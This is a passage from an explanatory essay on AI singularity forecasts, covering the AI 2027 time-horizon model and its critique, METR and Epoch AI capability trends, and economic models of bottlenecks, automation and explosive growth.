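T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T/(1 − 0.9) = 10T

If the first doubling takes seven months, METR's original figure, the horizon becomes infinite 70 months after March 2025, in January 2031. If it takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, in July 2028. Each month of error in the first doubling time moves the singularity date by ten months.

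The choice of target hardly affects the date, because the extra doublings needed to reach a more distant target take little time. The next table uses a starting point of 15 minutes, a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, and a year of 2,000 working hours. It leaves out the simulations' other adjustments.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Months at a constant doubling time | Months under the 10% rule |
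|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 | 37 |
| 1 trillion years | 53 | 238 | 45 |

Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but it takes only eight months longer to reach under the 10% rule, compared with more than two years longer under a constant doubling time.

### The critique of AI 2027 and the revisions

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out this insensitivity to the target in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The forecast is also insensitive to the starting point. When a Reddit user changed the initial horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, with a median of 2035.

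The infinity does not by itself discredit the model, because the simulation stops extending the curve at the target. The model's insensitivity to the target is a more serious problem, because the forecasters chose a target to express how hard they thought the job was, and the 10% rule makes that view almost irrelevant.

The 10% figure was also a guess, and the original simulations treated it as fixed. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, a 5% reduction would put the singularity 90 months away, and a 15% reduction would put it 30 months away. The caption of a graph on the scenario's website used 15%, while the simulations used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the graph only gave a rough sense of the model.

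AI 2027 gives several arguments that each doubling of the length of task AI can complete should take less time than the last. One is that a person who can do a week-long project needs few new skills to do a year-long one, so the later doublings should be easier. It suggests that going from a week to a year might be half as hard as going from an hour to a week. This fits the rule that each doubling takes 10% less time, since each step takes about six doublings and 0.9^6 is about 0.53. But titotal doubts that year-long projects need few new skills. An amateur can get through a week's programming by following tutorials, while a year-long project needs experience, and AI models have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

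A second argument was that an AI which outperforms humans at everything should have an infinite horizon. METR's method of calculating horizons allows this. Suppose a model's chance of success depends on a − b·log(task length), with even odds where this equals zero. The logarithm of the 50% horizon is then a/b. If b falls towards zero, meaning that longer tasks stop being harder for the model, the horizon goes to infinity even though the model still fails some tasks. A participant in the forum discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* finds this plausible because the slope b has been falling. The trend is noisy, though, and the same participant recommends extrapolating the horizon rather than the slope. *AI 2027* also expressed doubt that the horizon would ever become infinite, since even human success rates fall as tasks get longer.

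The model accounts separately for AI speeding up AI research and applies this speed-up to every curve, so the option labelled exponential accelerates too. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards, the result implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the contribution from AI assistants was 3% to 30%.

Lifland agreed with some of the criticisms, promised corrections and removed one argument for shrinking doubling times. The team also defended publishing an imperfect model, arguing that it shows readers where the dates come from and gives others something to improve. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response from outside the team, takes a similar view, although its author had set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the simulation. This is a good defence of publishing the code, but not of assigning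 a 40% probability to one particular curve.

Lifland's June 2025 revision treated the 10% figure as uncertain and moved the median arrival of a superhuman coder about two years later, to 2030 in the team's preferred method. It kept hyperbolic growth and raised the chance that growth would eventually become superexponential to about 90%, though in most simulations this happened only after the horizon had passed some further length. As titotal noted, this later start weakens one of the original arguments, because a recent speed-up can't be evidence for a model in which growth is still exponential today.

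An early result counted against the graph, though titotal had already shown that the graph did not represent the simulations. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* noted that the graph implied an 80% horizon of about four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, so reaching four hours by December would have required a doubling every six or seven weeks.

### Hyperbola or faster exponential

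A hyperbola and an exponential can look alike for years before they separate. Under the 10% rule, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon doubles slightly more than seven times in two years. An exponential with a doubling time of 3.3 months has the same start and end points, and the two curves never differ by more than a factor of about 1.6 in between. The 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model of 2025, was wider than that, from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320.

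If the observer extends the curves to 40 months, the exponential gives a horizon of about half a working year, while the hyperbola gives more than two centuries. Five months later, the hyperbola reaches infinity.

Fits to the actual data show the same problem. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points and found that they matched almost equally well. One follows the shrinking-doublings rule and reaches infinity before 2030. The other accelerates more gently, never becomes infinite, and gives a time horizon of a few months in 2030.

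METR's comparison in March 2025 found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. It covered models from 2019 to early 2025, so it included little of the faster growth since 2024. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. These falling doubling times suggest hyperbolic growth, but each estimate is based on only a handful of models.

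Some of the acceleration may come from how time horizons measure difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises with length, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model improved steadily, its time horizon would grow quickly through the first range and then more slowly.

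The timing fits this explanation. In METR's revised suite, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 82 days. Over the next nine months it rose to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every 113 days. Comparing single models is crude. The later pace is also still much faster than the original trend of doubling every 196 days, so the easy stretch can explain part of the burst around the end of 2024 but not why growth stayed fast afterwards.

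The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, which estimates each model's ability from the difficulty of the questions it answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to this index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, a set of mathematics tests and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. To imitate real forecasting, the analysts fitted each curve to the early data and checked its predictions for the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

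On the first three measures, two separate straight lines gave the best predictions. One covered older models, and the other, two to three times as steep, covered "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. On WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line did best. The time-horizon data are on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means exponential growth, so the best description there was a switch from one exponential to a faster one.

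This counts against a hyperbola, but not decisively. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on each measure. Epoch AI's hyperbolic candidate was also extreme for time horizons, because it made the logarithm of the horizon go to infinity as a hyperbola. The gentler curve from *AI 2027* was not among the eight candidates.

After that, the index showed little sign of continuous acceleration until very recently. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Extending that line gives a score of about 168 for early December 2026. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's data, now lists the best score as 174, which is about five months ahead of the line. The best models' scores are uncertain by about three points either way, so the gap is probably more than noise.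 It could be the start of a steeper line, a one-time jump or the early part of an upward curve.

Even a long straight line on the index would not rule out hyperbolic growth in some other quantity. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so it has no natural zero, and percentage growth and growth exponents are meaningless on it. To estimate ε, a forecaster must first convert points into a quantity that can meaningfully double, such as the research output of a fixed number of computers.

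### Stacked S-curves

Rapid growth could also come from a series of S-curves, each taking over as the previous one levels off. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, propose this for the whole history of AI, which has seen three waves of enthusiasm and two slumps. Their multi-logistic model adds up several logistic curves:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ/(1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

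Each wave i has a ceiling aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ at which it grows fastest, and a width wᵢ that sets how long it lasts. Jin and colleagues fitted the model to the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and checked it against counts of AI papers. They estimate that the current wave grows fastest in about 2024, and they expect it to fade around 2035 to 2040 unless someone makes a fundamental breakthrough. They conclude that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

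Allowing for several waves is a strength of the model, since a single exponential or hyperbola can't describe them. But it is based on counts of systems and papers, which can level off while the systems keep improving. Scores on the Epoch index rose more than twice as fast after September 2024 as they had for earlier models, which is hard to reconcile with a peak in 2024 if the peak is meant to describe ability.

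The data also ended in 2023, before the estimated midpoint. Until growth has clearly slowed, any estimate of a logistic curve's ceiling is close to a guess. METR gives this as a reason not to fit one to time horizons, since small changes in the data lead to wildly different ceilings. When titotal fitted a logistic curve to scores on another METR benchmark, the fit implied that AI had already almost reached its maximum, which titotal did not believe. Jin and colleagues also report that a logistic curve fits the number of papers on large language models better than an exponential. A logistic curve can hardly fit worse than an exponential, because its ceiling can be set high enough to make the two almost identical.

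A more specific version of the S-curve argument concerns reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Until recently it used a small part of the computing power for training, so companies could increase it very quickly. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the faster pace of progress to this increase and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of training compute. The index score of 174 suggests that no slowdown had begun by late 2026. The argument could still be right about 2027, and unlike a fitted ceiling, it is based on a cause that forecasters can track.

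Stacked S-curves, like Hanson's growth phases, allow a singularity if each wave arrives sooner and rises faster than the last. Jin and colleagues forecast a decline, assuming that no fourth wave follows. Their equation has no term for what causes a new wave, so it can't be used to predict whether AI systems that do research would bring one sooner.

### Measuring the feedback directly

Curves alone can't settle the question, so evidence about the research loop is more valuable. Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 suggests AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, the feedback is already happening in practice. But a doubling of pace is not enough to determine r. A tool that permanently doubled the speed of research, but never increased it further, would produce a faster exponential. Hyperbolic growth requires the speed-up to keep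 growing as the models get better.

Growth also depends on which parts of research the models can do. The equation dA/dt = A^(φ+λ) assumes that AI supplies all the research effort, including the choice of what to work on. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Their largest gains have come in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training can reward correct ones. As long as people must supply the judgement, doubling A does not double R, and growth can stay below the hyperbolic threshold even if r, measured for the whole research process, is above 1.

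## Bottlenecks and limits that can hold back the fastest process

A bottleneck is a slow input that other inputs cannot replace. Where one exists, another process can grow explosively and still add little to total output. Human judgement may hold back AI research in this way, and slow inputs can do the same to a whole economy.

The earlier example of a machine economy left out bottlenecks. It added machine output to human output, which assumes that either can replace the other. Power stations and power lines can't replace each other, so a country that builds a thousand times as many power stations but only twice as many lines can deliver only about twice as much electricity.

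### How easily one input replaces another

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a firm that wants to keep its costs down will use about σ% more computing per worker. Computing's share of the firm's spending then rises if σ is above 1, because the extra use outweighs the lower price, and falls if σ is below 1.

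A standard formula gives the output Y from a fast-growing input F and a slow-growing input S, here with equal weights:

Y = [½·F^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·S^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1, and then F grows a thousandfold while S doubles. If σ = 2, the formula averages the square roots of the inputs, 31.6 and 1.4, and squares the result, which gives an output of 273. If σ = 0.5, it averages 1/1000 and 1/2 and takes the reciprocal, which gives 4. The table adds three cases and assumes that each input is paid its marginal product.

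| Elasticity (σ) | Output after the change | Fast input's share of spending | Output if the fast input were infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 273 | 96% | infinite |
| 1 | 45 | 50% | infinite |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.2% | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | almost nothing | 2.5 |
| 0 | 2 | nothing | 2 |

Output grows at an average of the two inputs' growth rates, weighted by each input's share of spending. When the elasticity of substitution between the inputs, σ, is above 1, the weight shifts to the faster-growing input until output grows almost as fast as that input does. When σ is below 1, the weight shifts to the slower input, so output rises by only a finite amount even if the faster input grows hyperbolically and reaches its singularity date.

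The fastest process dominates the total when inputs can easily replace one another, but not when the economy needs them together.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described how sectors with slow productivity growth can come to dominate an economy. Performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did in 1800. Musicians' pay has risen anyway, because otherwise they would leave for industries where workers have become more productive. This has made concerts more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

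The fast sectors, meanwhile, shrink as a share of spending, so further progress in them adds less to overall growth. Farming once made up most of the economy. Machines and fertilizer made food cheap, but people with enough to eat don't want ten times as much, so farming shrank to a small share of spending in rich countries. Another large improvement in farming would now barely raise their overall growth. The economist Charles Jones gives a similar example from computing in *AI and Our Economic Future*. A person today has access to 100 million times as many transistors as someone in the 1970s, but is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

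In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for Baumol's cost disease in 89 categories of American consumer spending between 1929 and 2012. Categories whose relative prices fell tended to lose share, as Baumol would have expected, but this slowed growth in total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Unlike farming, information technology has not yet followed this pattern. Its prices fell steadily, but its share of spending rose.

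Even if consumers moved all their spending to the fastest sector, total consumption would grow only as fast as that sector. Nordhaus argues that growth without limit requires information to replace other inputs in production, because only then can the fast input be used to make more of itself.

### When automation leads to a singularity

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built Baumol's idea into a model of automation. Production consists of many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution below 1 between them. Machines do a share m of the tasks and people do the rest. As m rises, the same number of people concentrate on fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets done faster. In the long run, output grows in proportion to

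(1 − m)^(−1/(1−σ))

With σ = 0.5, this is 1/(1 − m)². If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year, indefinitely. Machines end up doing almost all the tasks, but so cheaply that their owners receive only about a third of income in one simulation. This could explain why growth didn't accelerate in the twentieth century even though automation continued throughout.

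For AI to raise output growth to 30% a year under the same formula, machines would have to take over about 12% of the remaining tasks each year, and investment would have to keep up. If the share of remaining tasks taken over each year kept rising, growth would accelerate.

Aghion and colleagues ask what would produce a singularity. If machines do every task in making goods, and technology keeps improving at its usual pace, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. If machines do every task in research, output can become infinite in finite time. If people must still do some fixed share of the tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, growth doesn't rise without limit and output doesn't become infinite in finite time.

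With σ equal to 1, partial automation can be enough. Let p be the automated share of production and q the automated share of research, and suppose that past ideas neither help nor hinder the search for new ones. More technology (A) lets the economy build up more capital, roughly in proportion to A^(1/(1−p)). That capital does research, so technology grows at a rate of

dA/dt ∝ A^(q/(1−p))

This is hyperbolic when the power of A exceeds 1, which means when p + q > 1. Machines that did 60% of each kind of work would be enough. (The published proof had an error in its last step, which Trammell found and repaired, and the result survived.)

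Aghion and colleagues consider an elasticity σ below 1 the natural case. If σ were above 1, machines could replace researchers well enough for ordinary investment to cause explosive growth without further automation, and no such explosion has happened. This argument is fairly strong for past machines but weaker for AI, which might be the first machine that can replace researchers.

Full automation of research might still fail to produce explosive growth if good ideas run out. In the equation dA/dt = K·A^φ, where K is the capital doing research, growth explodes only if φ is above zero. One well-known estimate of φ for the whole American economy is −2.1. At that value, each time technology doubles, keeping its growth rate the same takes more than eight times as much research. AI might be better than people at absorbing a huge stock of knowledge, but Aghion and colleagues argue that if ideas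 are running out like fish in a pond, better fishermen "would not change what is in the pond".

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

An economy heading for this kind of explosion should show early signs of it. In one of Nordhaus's simulations, information technology improves by 10% a year and σ is 1.25. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years, but capital's share of income starts to rise long before then. Nordhaus therefore looked for six signs in American data series, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

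| Sign | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (σ above 1) | Unclear: σ is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes: on course in about 100 years |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | No |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes: on course in more than 100 years |
| Hidden gains from computing show up in other industries | No |

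"On course" means heading for economic growth above 20% a year, which is how Nordhaus defined the singularity for this purpose. In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. Nordhaus extended that trend and estimated that the share would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years.

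Extrapolating a straight line is a poor way to predict when growth will explode, because the model being tested predicts that change will speed up. The two positive results are better evidence that nothing dramatic was close in 2014 than that nothing will happen before 2100. Nordhaus reached a similar conclusion in the final version, published in 2021. Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy, counted five of its tests as negative and two as pointing to about 2100. He concluded that an explosion before 2040 had become less likely, but his view of the decades after 2050 changed little.

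These data also predate nearly all of today's AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows a set of indicators that includes Nordhaus's six, with fixed rules for judging the strength of the evidence from each. The lab warns that the indicators can be consistent with a coming growth explosion without proving it.

Productivity, the most direct of the six signs, may have started to improve. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports one economist's view that the gains from AI are arriving, after productivity growth doubled in 2025. One good year is weak evidence, though. American productivity growth also picked up in the mid-1990s but faded about a decade later.

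### Whether computing power limits AI research

AI researchers need computers for experiments, but the condition given earlier for hyperbolic software progress, φ + λ > 1, assumes that researchers are the only input. If better software multiplies the researchers but not the computers, experiments could become the bottleneck.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how this changes the condition when the stock of computers is fixed. The result depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power for research. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computers by designing better experiments, and the old condition still applies. If σ is below 1, extra researchers eventually achieve almost nothing, and an explosion requires φ > 1. Ideas would then have to get easier to find so quickly that a human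 team of constant size could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from how much more computing OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used per employee when wages rose relative to the price of computing between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was 2.58, well above 1. When they instead measured computing by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that cannot replace each other at all.

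In the worked example above, a thousandfold increase in researchers and a doubling of the other input would produce about 330 times as much research effort if the elasticity were 2.58, and twice as much if it were zero.

The estimates disagree because a unit of computing became much cheaper while an experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If researchers need raw computing power, this looks like a switch to the cheaper input, so computing and labor must be easy to substitute for each other. But the best models grew so fast that the cost of one near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages. If researchers need experiments of that size, companies were spending a larger share on something that had become more expensive, as people do when they can't easily replace it.

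Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Taking account of model size completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw computing were the right measure. The version based on experiments has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the ratio of research to training spending only for OpenAI in 2024, when it was one to three, and they applied it to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of possible experiments never changed. Both versions rest on 27 observations.

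Researchers could also loosen this limit by making experiments smaller. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the full-size result, a company could run a thousand times as many. AI that steadily improved at this kind of prediction would allow more experiments on the same computers. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists the computers that train new models, the computers that run the AI researchers, and human labour as possible bottlenecks.

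### From lines of code to finished software

Software development provides better data on bottlenecks, because AI does some stages much faster than others and each stage leaves a record. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. For developers who have adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, the table shows activity as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools.

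| Stage | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Sets of changes saved ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Versions released to users | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. AI writes the code, but people still review it, combine it and decide when it is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what one stage produces and the human effort at the next. At that elasticity, the thousandfold increase in the first table raises output only 2.5-fold.

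The effect keeps weakening after release. The number of new apps has grown quickly since mid-2025 in Apple's store and in the store for Google's Chrome browser, and more slowly on Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to find the good ones.

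Counting releases probably understates the gain, since a release that fixes one error counts as much as one that rebuilds the program. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use. Even so, the study is direct evidence that the fastest stage of a process does not set the pace of the whole. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and the agents that followed eased the bottleneck by taking on later stages of the work, bringing the total gain to 30%.

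### The pace of organizations

Outside software, much of the slow work is institutional. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's abilities.

Their example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, because regulators want evidence of safety and bodies take time to respond. If discovery became a thousand times faster and trials stayed the same, the queue for trials would grow much faster than the supply of medicines.

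Narayanan and Kapoor had set out part of this view a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. Electricity is a good precedent for a technology that starts slowly but has a large effect. Factories took about four decades after the first power stations to reorganize around electric motors, and most of the gains came from that reorganization.

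Kapoor and colleagues are also sceptical of the strongest claims about automated research. They see AI's performance on open-ended work falling further and further behind its performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, which is sensible because such results can go out of date quickly.

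Some people who doubt that technological progress will explode still look for ways to ease bottlenecks. If clinical trials are the slow step, for example, they ask how to make trials faster, perhaps by testing some drugs in computer simulations. They agree with people who expect an explosion that bottlenecks can be eased, but the two groups disagree about whether institutions will do this at their usual speed or AI will do it at its own.

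### Automating the bottleneck

Davidson's 2021 report gave the fullest early reply to the bottleneck argument. He defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate, and put the probability of reaching it by 2100 at about 30%. By contrast, all the economists in the survey he relied on were at least 90% sure that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average this century, though the survey questions did not specifically cover AI or extreme outcomes.

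Davidson's main reply is that a bottleneck attracts efforts to remove it. If AI did 95% of the work in an economy, the remaining 5% would be holding back enormous gains, and a huge amount of intelligence would be available to automate that work or find a way to do without it. People also have a limited set of abilities, so a machine that matched all of them, including the ability to learn new jobs, would leave no work that only people could do.

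Full automation differs in kind from partial automation, so past experience may be a poor guide to its effects. Nordhaus, though sceptical about the timing, makes the same point with aircraft. Going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but flying with no pilot removes the limit.

Humans might keep some tasks because customers prefer a person, as many would for a carer or a priest. Davidson doubts that this alone could prevent explosive growth, because a single group without that preference could still achieve it. He also doubts that every country would let its spending on automated industry and weapons fall towards zero when its rivals could keep spending.

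Another reply is that even if some tasks are never automated, a lot of growth may happen before they matter. Suppose human care is the one essential task machines can't do. While care makes up a small share of spending, everything else can grow very fast and raise total output with it. Growth slows only once care takes up much of the economy's spending.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* shows that if AI does a share m of research tasks and is available in unlimited quantity, research capacity can rise to at most 1/(1 − m)^(1/(1−σ)) times what the human researchers could do alone.

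| Share of research tasks automated | Cap if σ = 0.25 | Cap if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 22 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 464 times | 10,000 times |
| 99.9% | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

If half of research tasks are automated, the remaining tasks tightly limit how much research can speed up. If 99% are automated, the remaining tasks still rule out a singularity, but research could be 464 times as fast as today's, which would be hard to tell from one. Most of the speedup comes from automating the last few per cent of tasks, and nobody knows how hard that will be.

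The caps could be too high. The formula assumes that human researchers can move to whatever work is left without losing skill, and that extra people speed that work up. But some work can't be sped up this way. For example, a two-year drug trial takes two years however many people run it. If the last tasks to resist automation consist largely of waiting, the real limits are much lower than those in the table.

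Davidson also asks why, if a single essential task can halt progress, none of the many thousands in the economy has done so yet. So far, people have improved such tasks or replaced them. This record is reasonable evidence against a sudden halt but weaker evidence against a gradual drag, and the slowdown in American productivity growth after its peak in the 1950s looks more like a drag.

Two years later, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the debate in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They weighed the argument that AI workers would restart the old feedback between output and population against objections that included regulation, physical bottlenecks in production and slow automation. They judged explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence was unwarranted.

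Later work debates how much bottlenecks slow growth rather than whether they exist. Jones thinks that automating intelligence could well raise growth above the 2% a year that the United States has averaged for 150 years, but expects weak links to slow the acceleration. The essay *Beware arguments from cost disease* (2025) points out that slow overall growth is compatible with a radical transformation of large parts of the economy and big gains in living standards, because statisticians weight each sector by its share of spending. A sector that becomes almost free therefore almost disappears from the growth rate. If AI made legal advice and tutoring nearly free, people would be much better off, and the growth figures could soon look normal again.

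On this evidence, a bottleneck is a good reason to doubt that output will follow AI's growth curve. A forecaster who expects little change also needs to explain why the slow task will stay slow.

### Physical limits and S-curves

The laws of physics will keep some tasks slow or stop them from improving. Computers became more than 100 billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, but power stations cannot improve nearly as much, because Carnot's theorem limits how much of a fuel's heat an engine can turn into work. The best gas-fired plants already turn more than 60% of the energy in their fuel into electricity, so no invention could double that figure. Aghion and colleagues argue that if electricity is essential, such limits may ultimately constrain growth even with superintelligent AI.

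Nordhaus replies that an economy can use a resource more efficiently even if it can't produce it more efficiently. The ENIAC, a 1940s computer, used about 55 watts for each calculation per second. By the mid-2010s, a desktop computer could do about ten trillion calculations per second on a total of 75 watts. Limited energy therefore did not limit computing, though it could if efficiency stopped improving.

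Reaching a limit on technology would also end the acceleration without ending growth. Davidson considers an economy in which machines do everything and technology can improve no further. Suppose that the machines produce half their value in goods each year, and that their owners reinvest 70% of this while wear destroys 5% of the machines. The stock of machines and total output would then both grow exponentially, at the very fast rate of 30% a year.

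Exponential growth must stop as well, because the Earth is finite. Humanity uses roughly 19 trillion watts of power, and the Earth receives about 173,000 trillion watts of sunlight, some 9,000 times as much. If energy use grew at the same rate as output, an economy growing at 3% a year would need all of that sunlight after about 300 years, and one growing at 30% a year would need it after about 35.

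A hyperbola that starts at 3% growth with ε = 1 reaches the same ceiling after 33 years, little more than a day before its singularity date. A ceiling this high removes the infinity but leaves almost all of the forecast unchanged. Limits on the growth rate could matter far sooner, as in the earlier example of growth capped at 5% a year. Power stations and mines take time to build. Large economies have grown about 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. Some populations of animals and microbes grow much faster than 30% a year, so such rates are possible for complex systems, but nobody has shown that an industrial economy can reach them.

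Modis's claim that all such growth eventually bends into an S-curve is almost certainly right in the very long run, but it applies equally to a process that will level off next year and to one that will first grow a billionfold. Someone in 1943 could have correctly said that computers could not keep getting faster forever without knowing how much faster they would get over the next seventy years. Forecasting with an S-curve requires identifying the limit that will slow growth and estimating how far away it is.

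## Why one extreme model can take over an average forecast

A forecaster who doesn't know how far away a limit to growth is can assign probabilities to several growth models and combine their predictions in a model mixture. The mixture multiplies each prediction by its model's probability and adds the results. The models describe the same economy, and at most one of them is true, so their predictions don't add up to a real total the way sales of butter and margarine do. The most extreme prediction can still make up most of the sum.

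### A one-in-ten chance of a singularity

Suppose that world output starts at 1. A forecaster gives 90% probability to steady growth of 3% a year and 10% to the curve 1/(1 − t/50), which becomes infinite in year 50. The mean forecast for year t is

0.9·e^(0.03t) + 0.1/(1 − t/50)

Output is as likely to be above the median as below it. Because the exponential model has more than half of the probability, the median is that model's prediction.

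| Year | Exponential (and median) | Hyperbola | Mean | Hyperbola's share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.12 | 2 | 2.11 | 9% |
| 40 | 3.32 | 5 | 3.49 | 14% |
| 45 | 3.86 | 10 | 4.47 | 22% |
| 49 | 4.35 | 50 | 8.9 | 56% |
| 49.9 | 4.47 | 500 | 54 | 93% |
| 50 | 4.48 | infinite | infinite | 100% |

The mean forecast stays close to the median for the first 45 years. The hyperbola does not account for half of the mean until about 15 months before the singularity date. All these forecasts are made in year 0 and assume the same 10% chance of a singularity by year 50. The mean for year 49.9 is 54, which neither model predicts, since the hyperbola puts output at about 500 and the other model puts it at about 4.5.

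Giving the hyperbola less probability only delays the point at which it dominates the mean. At 1%, it supplies at least half of the mean from about six weeks before the date. The mean in year 50 is still infinite, and would be even if the probability were one in a billion.

Random timing makes the mean even less useful. In the model Li and colleagues study, improvements arrive at random moments, so there is a tiny chance that a burst of them causes an explosion almost at once. Mean capability is therefore infinite at every future moment, and so is the mean of its logarithm.

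Averaging dates instead of output has the opposite effect. Suppose that growth g is 3% a year now and that the growth exponent ε is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The time left until the singularity is 1/(ε·g), so the median wait is 67 years. But exponents close to zero imply waits of thousands or millions of years, and these make the mean wait infinite. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Yet under the same assumptions, mean output is infinite from year 34 on. The median avoids both problems, and Roodman reports the median year of explosion.

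### Discount rates and the slowest future

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that one extreme case can similarly dominate an average when economists value the distant future. With a discount rate of r, a dollar that arrives in t years is worth e^(−r·t) dollars today. Nobody knows the right rate for centuries ahead, because it depends on how productive investment will be. Weitzman proposes averaging the discount factors, e^(−r·t), rather than the rates.

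Suppose that the rate is 5% with 90% probability and 1% with 10% probability. The average discount factor is

0.9·e^(−0.05t) + 0.1·e^(−0.01t)

The first term divided by the second is 9·e^(−0.04t), which shrinks towards zero. The terms are equal after 55 years, and after 200 years the second makes up 99.7% of the total. The effective discount rate falls from 4.6% to almost 1%, the rate that would apply if the unlikely scenario were certain, although its probability is still 10%. Fisher and Pry's substitutions follow the same algebra, with starting sales in place of probabilities. Mixed radioactive waste also behaves this way, because the fast-decaying substances soon disappear and the slowest then supplies nearly all the radiation.

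Here, the scenario with the slowest growth takes over the average. Weitzman associates high rates of return with extraordinary technological progress, and low rates with a disappointing century after the golden age of industry. The result also depends on the difference between the scenarios lasting. If rates drift very slowly back to a common average, the result can hold for centuries but fail over millennia.

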